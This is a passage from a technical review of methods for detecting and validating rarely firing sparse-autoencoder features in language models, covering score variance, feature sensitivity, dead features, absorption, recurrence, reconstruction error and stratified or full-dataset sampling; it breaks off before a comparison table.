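The five averages differ by up to 0.65, and the two models show almost the same pattern. If each feature's passages were drawn independently, chance differences would mostly average out over the roughly 240 features for Pythia, and the five averages would differ by only a few hundredths. Something other than chance must have raised or lowered the scores of all the features in a draw together. One possible cause is a shared random seed, which would pick the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages.

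This affects the main result, because the statistical model's draw variance includes only the variation between draws that all features share. The differences between the five averages account for about 44% of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores in this experiment. The intraclass correlation for draws also counts a shared shift as disagreement, which helps explain why it was slightly negative for simulation and purity. The 59% and 67% are therefore poor estimates of how much a new random set of passages would change a feature's score.

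The rankings are better evidence, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. With about 240 features, two random top tens would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the top tens shared slightly fewer than that on Pythia and about that many on Apertus. For purity, the overlap was roughly twice the chance level, which is still only about one feature in ten. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with two or three shared features on Pythia.

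For detection, the overlap was about twice the chance level on Pythia and no better than chance on Apertus, but tied scores may explain some of this. The test uses ten passages on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't, so scores move in steps of 0.05. Hundreds of features therefore share a few possible scores, and which of the tied features make the top ten is partly arbitrary.

The experiment may also have handled rarer features poorly. On the Pile, only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features in the corpus comparison fired in ten or more passages, so many features in the draw experiment probably fired in far fewer than 100. Van der Ben and colleagues do not explain what filled the rest of these features' lists. If it was passages in which the features did not fire, the descriptions of these features were based largely on irrelevant text. Van der Ben and colleagues also do not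 break down the scores by firing rate, which would have shown whether rarer features had less stable scores.

Their practical advice is sound regardless. They recommend scoring the same features on several draws, checking that the results agree, and reporting the corpus, its size, and how the passages were chosen. They also tried comparing the descriptions as a less demanding check. The descriptions remained similar even when the scores changed, but their similarity measure does not seem to separate related descriptions from unrelated ones well. It gave 0.81 out of 1 to a set of descriptions that they say have no obvious concept in common, compared with an average of 0.84 across corpora on Pythia.

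### Writing new passages instead of finding them

All of these methods start from passages on which the feature fired, so they miss passages that contain the concept but on which the feature didn't fire. A feature described as "harmful requests" might fire on only a fifth of harmful requests, and its list of examples would look just as convincing as if it fired on all of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, check for this by having a language model write new passages. From a sample of 2 million tokens, they collect 15 short passages on which a feature fires, and ask the model for ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They do not give the model a description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the feature less likely to fire on the new passages, apparently because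 some descriptions were too general.

They first applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Low sensitivity could result from bad imitations by the language model, so people compared 62 of the failed passages with real examples, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They judged 79% of the failed passages to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for real passages on which the feature did fire. Most failures therefore seem to come from the feature rather than the imitations. A few may have happened because the new passage began with the relevant words, which left the feature without its usual context.

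Wider SAEs had less sensitive features. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven sets of smaller SAEs, each with a different design. The test itself could cause part of the decline, because features in wider SAEs tend to be more specific, and 15 examples may not be enough to show exactly what activates such a feature. The human check covered only features that were easy to interpret, so it doesn't rule this out.

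For someone looking for rare concepts, a drop in sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.86 hardly matters, because a sample needs to be only about 8% larger to catch the feature firing as often. An individual feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 is a bigger problem. It needs five times as much text as a perfectly sensitive one, and its failure to fire on a passage is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

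Unlike van der Ben and colleagues, Tian and colleagues checked whether firing rate mattered. Among the features they tested in the million-feature SAE, the correlation between firing rate and sensitivity was only −0.06. Wider SAEs still had less sensitive features after the researchers adjusted for firing rate.

But this covers only fairly common features. To provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, a feature must fire at least once every 133,000 tokens or so, on average. Tian and colleagues also excluded features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Altogether, they excluded 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature SAE.

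For a thulium feature, researchers could start with fewer examples, or write the first ones by hand if they already suspect what the feature stands for. But with only two or three examples, the language model would have to guess which of their shared properties matter, and it could easily write ten passages about surgical lasers instead of thulium.

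## Is a feature that almost never fires a rare concept or an artefact?

A low firing rate alone isn't enough to tell a rare concept from an artefact. The San Francisco feature that Neuronpedia lists for GPT-2 Small fires on 0.008% of tokens. Barez and colleagues give 0.01% as an example of a rate below which researchers might call a feature dead, though they say the cut-off should depend on the setting. At that cut-off, a feature for a major city would count as dead. But researchers have also found thousands of features with equally low rates that didn't seem to stand for anything.

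### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

In 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Anthropic's early SAE work on a very small language model. About 60% of the features in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and a clear gap in firing rate separated them from the other features. He couldn't interpret them, and removing them all lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

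Almost all of these features had encoder weights that pointed the same way, and only their decoder directions varied. For 97.5% of them, the encoder weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On one input, 95% of the features fired at once. If they had stood for thousands of rare concepts, their encoder weights should have pointed in many different directions.

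When Nanda trained another SAE with a different random seed, it had a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction (a similarity of 0.96), so the shared direction wasn't an accident of the starting weights. He never worked out what the direction meant. An SAE whose weights were kept at right angles to it formed a similar cluster along another direction. He also observed that the features' firing rates began to rise late in training. That fits poorly with one suggestion made at the time, that the features were useless and slowly dying, so their firing rates only reflected when training had stopped.

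Nanda's SAE formed this cluster despite resampling, which periodically gives dead features new weights. Anthropic's original method based these weights on inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly, but Nanda used a simpler version. Researchers have since added two other methods, which are training dead features with an auxiliary loss to reconstruct what the active features miss, and starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions. Using both, Lim, Dasari and colleagues had only 0.17% dead features in one set of SAEs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

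However, the auxiliary loss could harm a genuine rare feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treat a feature as dead once it has been silent for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would count as dead almost all the time. The auxiliary loss could then keep pulling a feature for thulium, for example, towards other concepts between mentions of the element.

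### What counts as dead?

If a feature fires once in 12 million tokens on average, the chance that it stays silent in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to check for dead features is

$$e^{-10/12} \approx 43\%$$

If a feature fires ten times in each document where it appears, and the sample consists of whole documents, the chance that the sample misses the feature is 92%. Some of the 65% of features that looked dead in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE may therefore work properly.

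Other researchers use different samples. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) sets the limit at 5 million inputs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count dead features over a million samples of artificial data. The table shows how often a working feature would fail each test:

| Test | Inputs without firing | Fires once in 100,000 inputs | Fires once in 12 million inputs |
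|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 164,000 | 19% | 99% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1 million | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Weather model | 5 million | Under 0.01% | 66% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 10 million | Under 0.01% | 43% |

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids the problem by using the weights instead of a sample. It counts a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, so a thulium feature could pass without firing once. But the test can't show what the feature represents, or whether it represents anything.

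Many dead features have nothing to do with rare concepts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same training recipe gave almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. It attributes the dead features to a few dimensions with extreme values, which shift all the activations far to one side. A feature whose starting weights point in the opposite direction gets a negative encoder output on every input, so it never fires and gets no training signal.

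The number of active features allowed per token can have an equally large effect. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a small model, Pythia-70M, using the same text each time. With 64 active features per token, 0.17% of the features were dead, but with 256, 69% were, even though the text contained the same rare concepts.

Using artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some features they had counted as dead did fire, but too rarely to be faithful detectors of even the rarest direction in the data. They suspect that training had settled on a poor solution.

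### Feature absorption

A feature can also fire rarely because other features fire in its place on some examples of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track the first letter of a word in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead. They call this "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one's function.

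The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" have directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. If each has its own feature, the word "short" activates both, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. The feature for "short" can instead have a vector that is the sum of the two directions, with length $\sqrt{2}$. That feature alone then gives an equally good reconstruction, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

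Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with four concepts. A general concept occurred on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always alongside the general one. The SAE's feature for the general concept fired only when that concept occurred without the specific one, or on 20% of inputs. A real concept can have many specific cases. If features for those cases covered 99% of a common concept's occurrences, the general feature would fire only on the remaining 1% and might look like a feature for a rare concept.

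They also checked that the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter. They trained a linear classifier to recognise words that start with S. The "short" feature's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it added a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the part of its vector along the classifier's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

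Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it included only cases where the main features did not fire at all and one other feature clearly took over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, adds a measure of partial absorption.

A thulium feature may fire on every mention of the metal in place of a more general feature for metals. But if the SAE also has a feature for thulium lasers, that feature may fire instead of the thulium feature on most mentions of thulium in the urology literature.

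### Do rarely firing features recur?

If a feature reflects something in the language model, other SAEs trained on the same activations should often find it too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, tested this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. They matched each feature to a partner in an SAE with a different seed and compared the directions:

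| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest features matched worst on average, but their similarities varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some of them probably recurred.

A feature with no good match in another run may still represent a real concept. In artificial data with more concepts than the SAE had features, Song and colleagues found that the number of features a group of concepts received grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group half as common got about 38% as many features. When an SAE can represent only some of the rare concepts, different runs may well learn different ones.

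One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a detection test. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. The first feature seems to represent a real, specific concept that the second SAE missed.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their lower firing rate, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

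But 0.18% is about one token in 560, which is far more frequent than the tail. The descriptions of the unstable features also suggest word fragments more than rare concepts. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even these features aren't just noise, because the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same region of activation space. They simulated how this could happen with 100 concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because each SAE divided the plane differently. In such a case, the SAEs find a real region but divide it arbitrarily.

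Their control experiment gives a reason to test for recurrence as well as read descriptions. They trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Few of the features recurred, but the features' descriptions could still get high detection scores.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the properties of a feature in one SAE predict whether it will recur in others. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen recurring feature above a randomly chosen non-recurring one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Firing rate alone scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2 Small. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, which scored 0.82 on Pythia-70M. Adding firing rate to crowding improved the score by only 0.002.

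Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable. Because a crowded feature could be matched by mistake to a neighbour of its true counterpart, they also checked whether matched features fired on the same tokens. The matched features generally did, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches had almost no correlation. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every SAE learns features for.

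This result seems to contradict Song and colleagues' because the two studies mostly cover different features. Lim and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In the table above, similarity for nearly all features beyond that rate ranges only from 0.84 to 0.89. It drops sharply among the rarer features that they excluded. So firing rate barely helps predict whether a fairly common feature will recur, and nobody has tested whether crowding helps predict this for the rarest ones.

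### Testing a single feature

Suppose an SAE has a feature that fired three times in 10 million tokens, each time near the word "thulium". It could be a thulium feature, what remains of a feature for lasers after absorption, or an artefact that happened to fire there. These possibilities predict different results:

| Test | Thulium | Lasers, after absorption | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New passages about thulium | Fires on nearly all | Fires on some of those about lasers | Fires on few, or without a pattern |
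| New passages about other lasers | Silent | Fires on some | Fires on few, or without a pattern |
| Linear classifier for the concept | Mostly agrees with the feature | Also detects lasers where the feature is silent | Doesn't match the feature |
| Switching the feature off where it fires | Model gets worse at predicting text about thulium | Model gets worse at predicting text about lasers | Little effect |
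| SAE with another seed | Often has a similar feature | May divide lasers differently | Usually has no similar feature |

The easiest test is to run the feature on new passages, and the most useful ones vary the context. If all three original passages were about kidney stones, the new ones should include a chemistry textbook's description of thulium, a passage about thulium in an X-ray machine, and one about kidney surgery with a different laser.

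A classifier can show whether the model has information that the feature misses. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption this way, when their classifier identified "short" as a word that starts with S and the feature did not. But training a classifier takes many labelled examples. If it has thousands of weights and only a dozen passages about thulium to learn from, it can separate those passages from other text perfectly by chance, so researchers have to test it on passages it hasn't seen.

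When researchers switch a feature off, they should measure the effect only where the feature fires. Switching off a feature that fires once in 12 million tokens hardly changes the average loss, even if the feature is essential for those few tokens. Switching a feature off also provides evidence that the other tests cannot, because, as Lim and colleagues note, two features can fire on the same tokens without playing the same role in the model's calculations.

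Checking whether a feature recurs in an SAE trained with another seed gives the weakest evidence. The encoder direction of Nanda's ultra-low-frequency cluster recurred almost exactly, but he couldn't find a concept behind it. A genuine rare feature may fail to recur because the other SAE lacked the capacity for it. Longer training also tends to make features more reproducible, so a missing match may only mean that one SAE hadn't been trained for long enough.

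### Concepts without a feature

The opposite problem occurs when the model represents a concept but researchers find no feature for it. Several features may represent the concept together. Chanin and colleagues found that one SAE had separate features for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L", rather than a single feature for both. They detect such cases by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. A clear improvement from one to two suggests that the concept is split between the two features.

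Several features can also combine to describe one concept. Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder vectors of the first, broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". An SAE without an Einstein feature might represent him using those parts, and thulium using features for metals, rare earths and lasers, all of which fire far more often than thulium occurs.

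The information may also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call the unexplained variance "dark matter" and test how much of this error a linear function of the original activation can predict. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it could predict about half, with a range from 15% to 72%.

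Such a high figure suggests that the SAEs systematically miss whole regions of activation space. As the SAEs grew with sparsity held constant, the predictable part of the error shrank, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues infer that concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet lie mostly in the predictable part. If they are right, making SAEs larger won't remove the unpredictable part.

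To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the unpredictable part, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

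None of this shows that rare concepts make up much of the dark matter. Engels and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on about 247,000 tokens. A word that occurs once in 100 million tokens has only a 0.25% chance of appearing in that much text.

To find out where the information about thulium is, a researcher could train separate linear classifiers on the original activations, the SAE's reconstructions, and the errors. If the classifier trained on the original activations works, the model represents thulium linearly. If the one trained on the reconstructions also works, the active features together carry the information. If the one trained on the errors works but the one trained on the reconstructions doesn't, the SAE has left the information out.

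The passages that don't mention thulium need careful selection. Erbium is also a rare-earth metal used in surgical lasers, so features for metals, rare earths and lasers would fire on both. A classifier trained on the reconstructions could use these features to easily tell thulium from ordinary web text, but still fail to tell it from erbium.

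## What changes when the whole dataset is read in chunks, or sampled by strata?

If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens, a uniform random sample of three million tokens will probably miss it. Researchers can avoid this by running the entire dataset through the model and the SAE. If that takes too much compute, they can sample more heavily from the kinds of text likely to contain rare concepts, and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

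### Reading everything, one chunk at a time

A billion tokens of English text take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on any laptop. If each activation consists of 2,000 two-byte numbers, the activations for that text take up 4 terabytes. A chunked full pass avoids storing them all by keeping only a short record for each feature:

1. Load a chunk of the dataset, such as a million tokens of complete documents.
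2. Run the language model on it as far as the SAE's layer, and encode the activations with the SAE.
3. For every feature that fires, update its counts of tokens and documents.
4. If a firing is stronger than the weakest entry in the feature's list of strongest examples, replace that entry.
5. Give every firing a chance to enter a random reserve, which holds examples of all strengths.
6. Delete the activations and load the next chunk.

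The reserve should be a fair sample of all the feature's firings, although nobody knows in advance how many there will be. The standard solution is reservoir sampling. A reserve with room for $s$ examples keeps the first $s$ firings. After that, firing number $t$ enters with probability $s/t$ and replaces a random entry. An earlier firing was in the reserve with probability $s/(t-1)$, and the new one replaces it with probability $s/t \times 1/s = 1/t$. The chance that it is still there afterwards is

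$$\frac{s}{t-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{s}{t}$$

which is the same as for the new one.

If a feature fires no more than $s$ times, its reserve keeps every example, so a reserve of 1,000 drops no examples of the rarest features. If each entry takes 16 bytes to store the document, position and strength, a million features need at most 16 gigabytes, however long the dataset is. It is better to admit at most one firing per document, because rare words come in clusters and a single article about thulium could otherwise fill the reserve.

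The reserve matters more as the dataset gets larger, because the strongest examples become less typical. A feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens fires 1,000 times in 10 million tokens and 100,000 times in a billion. The 20 strongest examples are the top 2% of its activations in the smaller dataset but the top 0.02% in the larger one, so a description based only on them would probably get narrower.

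Storing the location of each example instead of a short excerpt also helps, because a researcher can then retrieve as much of the document as necessary. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to work badly for features that depend on a longer context.

### The cost of a billion tokens

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. For a model with 2 billion parameters, that is 4 billion operations per token, or $4 \times 10^{18}$ for a billion tokens. A data-centre GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would take 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. If the SAE's layer is in the middle of the model, the pass can stop there, which saves about half the time.

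A standard SAE encoder adds about $2DF$ operations per token, where $D$ is the number of values in each activation vector and $F$ is the number of features. With $D = 2{,}000$ and $F = 65{,}536$, this is only 7% of the model's own computation. With a million features, it is 4 billion operations, as many as the model itself uses.

Passes of this size are feasible even for very large models. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes running 3 billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed about six hours, or 160 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive approach, the job would have taken almost a year.

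Much of the engineering went into tracking where each activation came from. To run efficiently, the software mixes tokens from unrelated documents in one batch and splits long documents across several batches. Goodfire therefore labels each piece with its document and position, then sorts the pieces. A search for rare concepts needs the same labels, because without them it's impossible to count documents or look up the passage where a feature fired.

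Goodfire wanted the activations to train an SAE, so it kept them, at a cost of about 33 terabytes for a single layer. Keeping only the SAE's output takes much less space. If 100 features are active on each token, and each takes six bytes (four for the feature's number and two for its strength), a billion tokens take up

$$10^9 \times 100 \times 6 \text{ bytes} = 600 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Saving every firing lets researchers ask new questions later, such as which features fire together, without running the model again. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the Delphi software library, describes a similar format. Delphi saves the strength and location of each firing and splits the files by feature, so a researcher can study one feature without loading the others. Delphi's standard example reads only the first 10 million tokens of a dataset, one hundredth of the pass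 in this calculation.

### What a full pass still misses

Reading the whole dataset removes sampling error within it. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens should turn up about 100 times in a billion, enough to describe its feature and test the description. A feature that fires once in 12 million tokens often looks dead in a 10-million-token sample, but it would fire about 83 times in the full billion.

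Even the whole dataset is usually a sample of something larger. A concept that occurs on average once per billion tokens of web text has a 37% chance of being absent from a billion-token sample. If the dataset contains no chatbot conversations, reading all of it won't reveal a feature that fires only in those conversations.

A full pass also can't find a concept for which the SAE has no feature, or remove false firings. If a thulium feature fires wrongly 100 times for every correct firing, about 99% of the random reserve will be false firings, however much text is read. The list of strongest examples might still show what the feature stands for, if the feature fires more strongly on real mentions of thulium.

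### Sampling by strata

Some datasets are too large to read in full. Reading ten trillion tokens on one GPU would take more than six years, even with the 2-billion-parameter model.

For a stratified sample, researchers divide the dataset into groups called strata, such as medical text, legal text and computer code, and decide how much to draw from each. Let stratum $h$ make up a share $W_h$ of the dataset. If a feature fires $k_h$ times in the $n_h$ tokens drawn from it, the estimate of its firing rate in the whole dataset is

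$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

The formula weights the rate within each stratum by the stratum's real size, so researchers can sample a stratum far more heavily than its share of the dataset without biasing the estimated total.

Consider a concept that occurs once per 100,000 tokens in medical text and nowhere else. Medical text makes up 1% of the dataset, so the concept's overall frequency is one in 10 million. A uniform sample of three million tokens contains about 30,000 medical tokens and 0.3 occurrences. If the researchers instead draw 1.5 million tokens from medical text and 1.5 million from everything else, they can expect 15 occurrences, and the chance of finding none falls from 74% to about one in three million. With 15 occurrences, the estimate is

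$$0.01 \times \frac{15}{1{,}500{,}000} + 0.99 \times \frac{0}{1{,}500{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

which is correct. Without the weights it would be one in 200,000, or 50 times too high.

These chances assume that occurrences are independent. If researchers draw whole documents, and each document that mentions the concept does so ten times, the 15 occurrences come from 1.5 documents on average, and the chance of missing the concept entirely is 22%.

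*AudioSAE* (2026) applies the same idea to training data instead of an analysis sample. Its training mixture gives extra weight to music and environmental sounds, because speech would otherwise dominate.

### When the strata don't match the concept

The gain in the medical example comes from the match between the strata and the concept. Let $a_h$ be the share of the sample that comes from stratum $h$, and $p_h$ the concept's frequency there. The expected number of occurrences, compared with a uniform sample of the same size, is

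$$\frac{\sum_h a_h\, p_h}{\sum_h W_h\, p_h}$$

If the concept is equally common in every stratum, the $p_h$ cancel and the ratio is 1, whatever the split. For example, dividing documents by odd and even serial numbers brings no gain, and neither does separating medical text from other text when the concept is equally common in both.

The estimated frequency of such a concept becomes less precise. Other text makes up 99% of the dataset, but an equal split takes only half of the sample from it, so each of its sampled tokens has to be weighted more heavily. The estimate is then about as precise as one from a uniform sample of 1.53 million tokens, so in effect almost half of the sample is wasted. A concept found only outside medical text loses almost half of its expected occurrences in the sample.

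Drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size mostly avoids this. According to *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008), a proportional sample is at least as precise as a simple random one if the sampling is with replacement, so that the same item can come up twice. But a proportional sample of three million tokens still contains 30,000 medical tokens and, on average, 0.3 occurrences of the rare medical concept, so it doesn't help find it.

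A compromise is to draw half of the sample uniformly and split the other half equally among the strata. Every concept then keeps at least half of the occurrences expected in a fully uniform sample, however many strata there are. In the medical example, researchers would still expect 7.7 occurrences, about 25 times as many as in a uniform sample.

Strata that only partly match the concept can also mislead. Suppose the medical concept also occurs in other text, once per 10 million tokens. There is so much more of this other text that it contains about half of all occurrences. The equal split yields 15 occurrences in medical text but, 86% of the time, none elsewhere. When it yields none elsewhere, the estimated frequency is about half the true one, and all the examples are medical. If the concept is thulium, the feature might well be described as "surgical lasers".

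Researchers who know what they are looking for can do better by searching the whole dataset with a fast method and running the language model only on the matches. A text search for "thulium" takes minutes. Survey researchers face the same problem when they want to interview members of a small group. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* explains that this is relatively straightforward when the sampling list shows who belongs to the group, and a major challenge when it doesn't. Researchers have no such list for concepts that nobody has thought of.

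### Letting an SAE choose the examples

An SAE could take the place of the missing list by showing which documents contain rare features. Researchers have tried this on images, to choose training examples for image classifiers. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, used an SAE with 16,384 features to record which visual concepts each image contained. They then built a subset by repeatedly adding the image that most increased

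$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_{ic}\Big)$$

where $S$ is the subset and $x_{ic}$ is the strength of feature $c$ in image $i$. If every strength is 1, the first image with a given feature adds 0.69 to the total, and the hundredth adds only 0.01. The logarithm therefore pushes the selection towards concepts that the subset still lacks.

They also gave an image extra credit for concepts found in similar images, to avoid filling the subset with oddities. They tested this method against random selection by using each to choose 10% of a collection of 23,929 bird photographs. Their subset contained 8,951 of the SAE's features, compared with 7,973 in the random subset. One feature, which responded to human hands, fired on 160 photographs in the collection. Their subset included 60 of these, compared with 20 in the random subset.

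Coverage is a weak test, because the SAE that counted the features had also guided the selection. The accuracy of the resulting classifiers is better evidence, because it is measured without the SAE. Accuracy rose from 35.6% with random selection to 42.9% with the SAE-guided selection. On ImageNet, a much broader collection, the gain was under one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each image for rarity alone, by adding up $1/\rho_c$ over its active features, where $\rho_c$ is the share of images on which feature $c$ fires. Selecting by this score increased the share of rare concepts 8.2-fold, but accuracy fell to 33.1%, lower than with random selection. The chosen images often resembled few others.

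The same score applied to text might well favour corrupted documents that activate useless features. But the credit for similar images isn't a good remedy for an auditor, because if a trigger phrase appears in a single document that resembles no other, the auditor most needs to see that document.

*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses essentially the same rarity score, but combines it with a score for common features and chooses a new subset in every round of training. A penalty for repeated use keeps the same examples from being chosen every time. Zhou, Hua and colleagues show that if example $i$ enters a subset of size $K$ with frequency $\pi_i$, its training weight is $\pi_i/K$ instead of the usual $1/N$ for a dataset of size $N$.

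Counts of features have the same bias, and researchers can correct it by dividing each document's count by its chance of selection. This is impossible if they take only the highest-ranked documents, because the others had no chance of selection. To recover true frequencies, they have to draw documents at random and give even the lowest-ranked ones some chance.

Both rarity scores and the method of Zhang and colleagues require the SAE to encode the entire dataset first. Researchers could keep records for every feature during that pass, which makes selecting text afterwards less useful for analysis. Selection makes sense mainly when the next step takes much more compute, for example when a small model chooses text for a very large one.

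The other problem is circular, because an SAE can't detect concepts that it never learned. If it has no thulium feature, a document about thulium activates features for metals and lasers, which are far more common, so the document gets a low rarity score.

Zhang and colleagues found that an SAE trained on ImageNet selected photographs about as well as SAEs trained on the collections themselves. This is reassuring about the overall results, but the SAEs may all have missed the same rare concepts. Strata based on something other than the SAE, such as source, date or language, avoid this problem, though they may have others.

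### What analysts sample in practice

Researchers also use SAEs to study datasets themselves. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran texts from many sources through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE's features fired on each text. To compare two datasets, they took the share of documents in each that a feature fired on, subtracted one share from the other, and looked at the features with the largest differences.

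Their samples were small. The table shows how common a concept has to be for a random sample of each size to have a 95% chance of containing it:

| Text | Documents | Concept has to occur in about |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts, with each model's answers | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Programming problems | 2,000 | 1 in 670 |
| Internet comments | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Texts from the Pile | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
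| Training examples for the model Tulu-3 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

These samples are large enough to detect the differences that Jiang and colleagues report, such as Grok-4 clarifying ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other models. But a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

Reading more answers would not be enough, because the method ranks features by difference in frequency. If one model did something in 100 out of a million answers and another never did it, the evidence of a real difference would be very strong, but the gap would be only 0.01 percentage points. The corresponding feature would probably rank far below the top 200 that Jiang and colleagues examined. Ranking by statistical significance, or by the ratio of the two frequencies, would place rare behaviour higher.

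Their method for finding correlations is better suited to rare concepts. It scores a pair of features by

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\, p_j}}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of documents on which each feature fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which both do. Two features that always fire together score 1, however rare they are. In one test, Jiang and colleagues added 10 artificial texts to 990 from the Pile, including some in Croatian with many emojis. The method picked out the planted combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them in some runs and missed them in others. Very small counts are still a problem, because two unrelated features that each fire in only one document, the same one, also score 1.

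The method also found an odd pattern in the Tulu-3 training examples, where answers to maths problems often ended with "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then showed that Tulu-3 had learned to write this, sometimes even in answers to programming questions. An auditor might hope to find a hidden trigger the same way, but if the trigger appears in one training example out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

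Another gap that matters to auditors is that only 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 features had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because its makers removed many of the harmful features before releasing it. Whatever the reason, a larger sample or better strata would not bring those features back.

### Comparing the methods

No published study seems to compare a uniform sample, a stratified sample and a full pass for interpreting the same SAE. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they compare training sets for image classifiers. For now the case rests on arithmetic. The table returns to the concept that occurs once per 100,000 tokens of medical text, in a dataset of a billion tokens. The times are for the 2-billion-parameter model, without the SAE:

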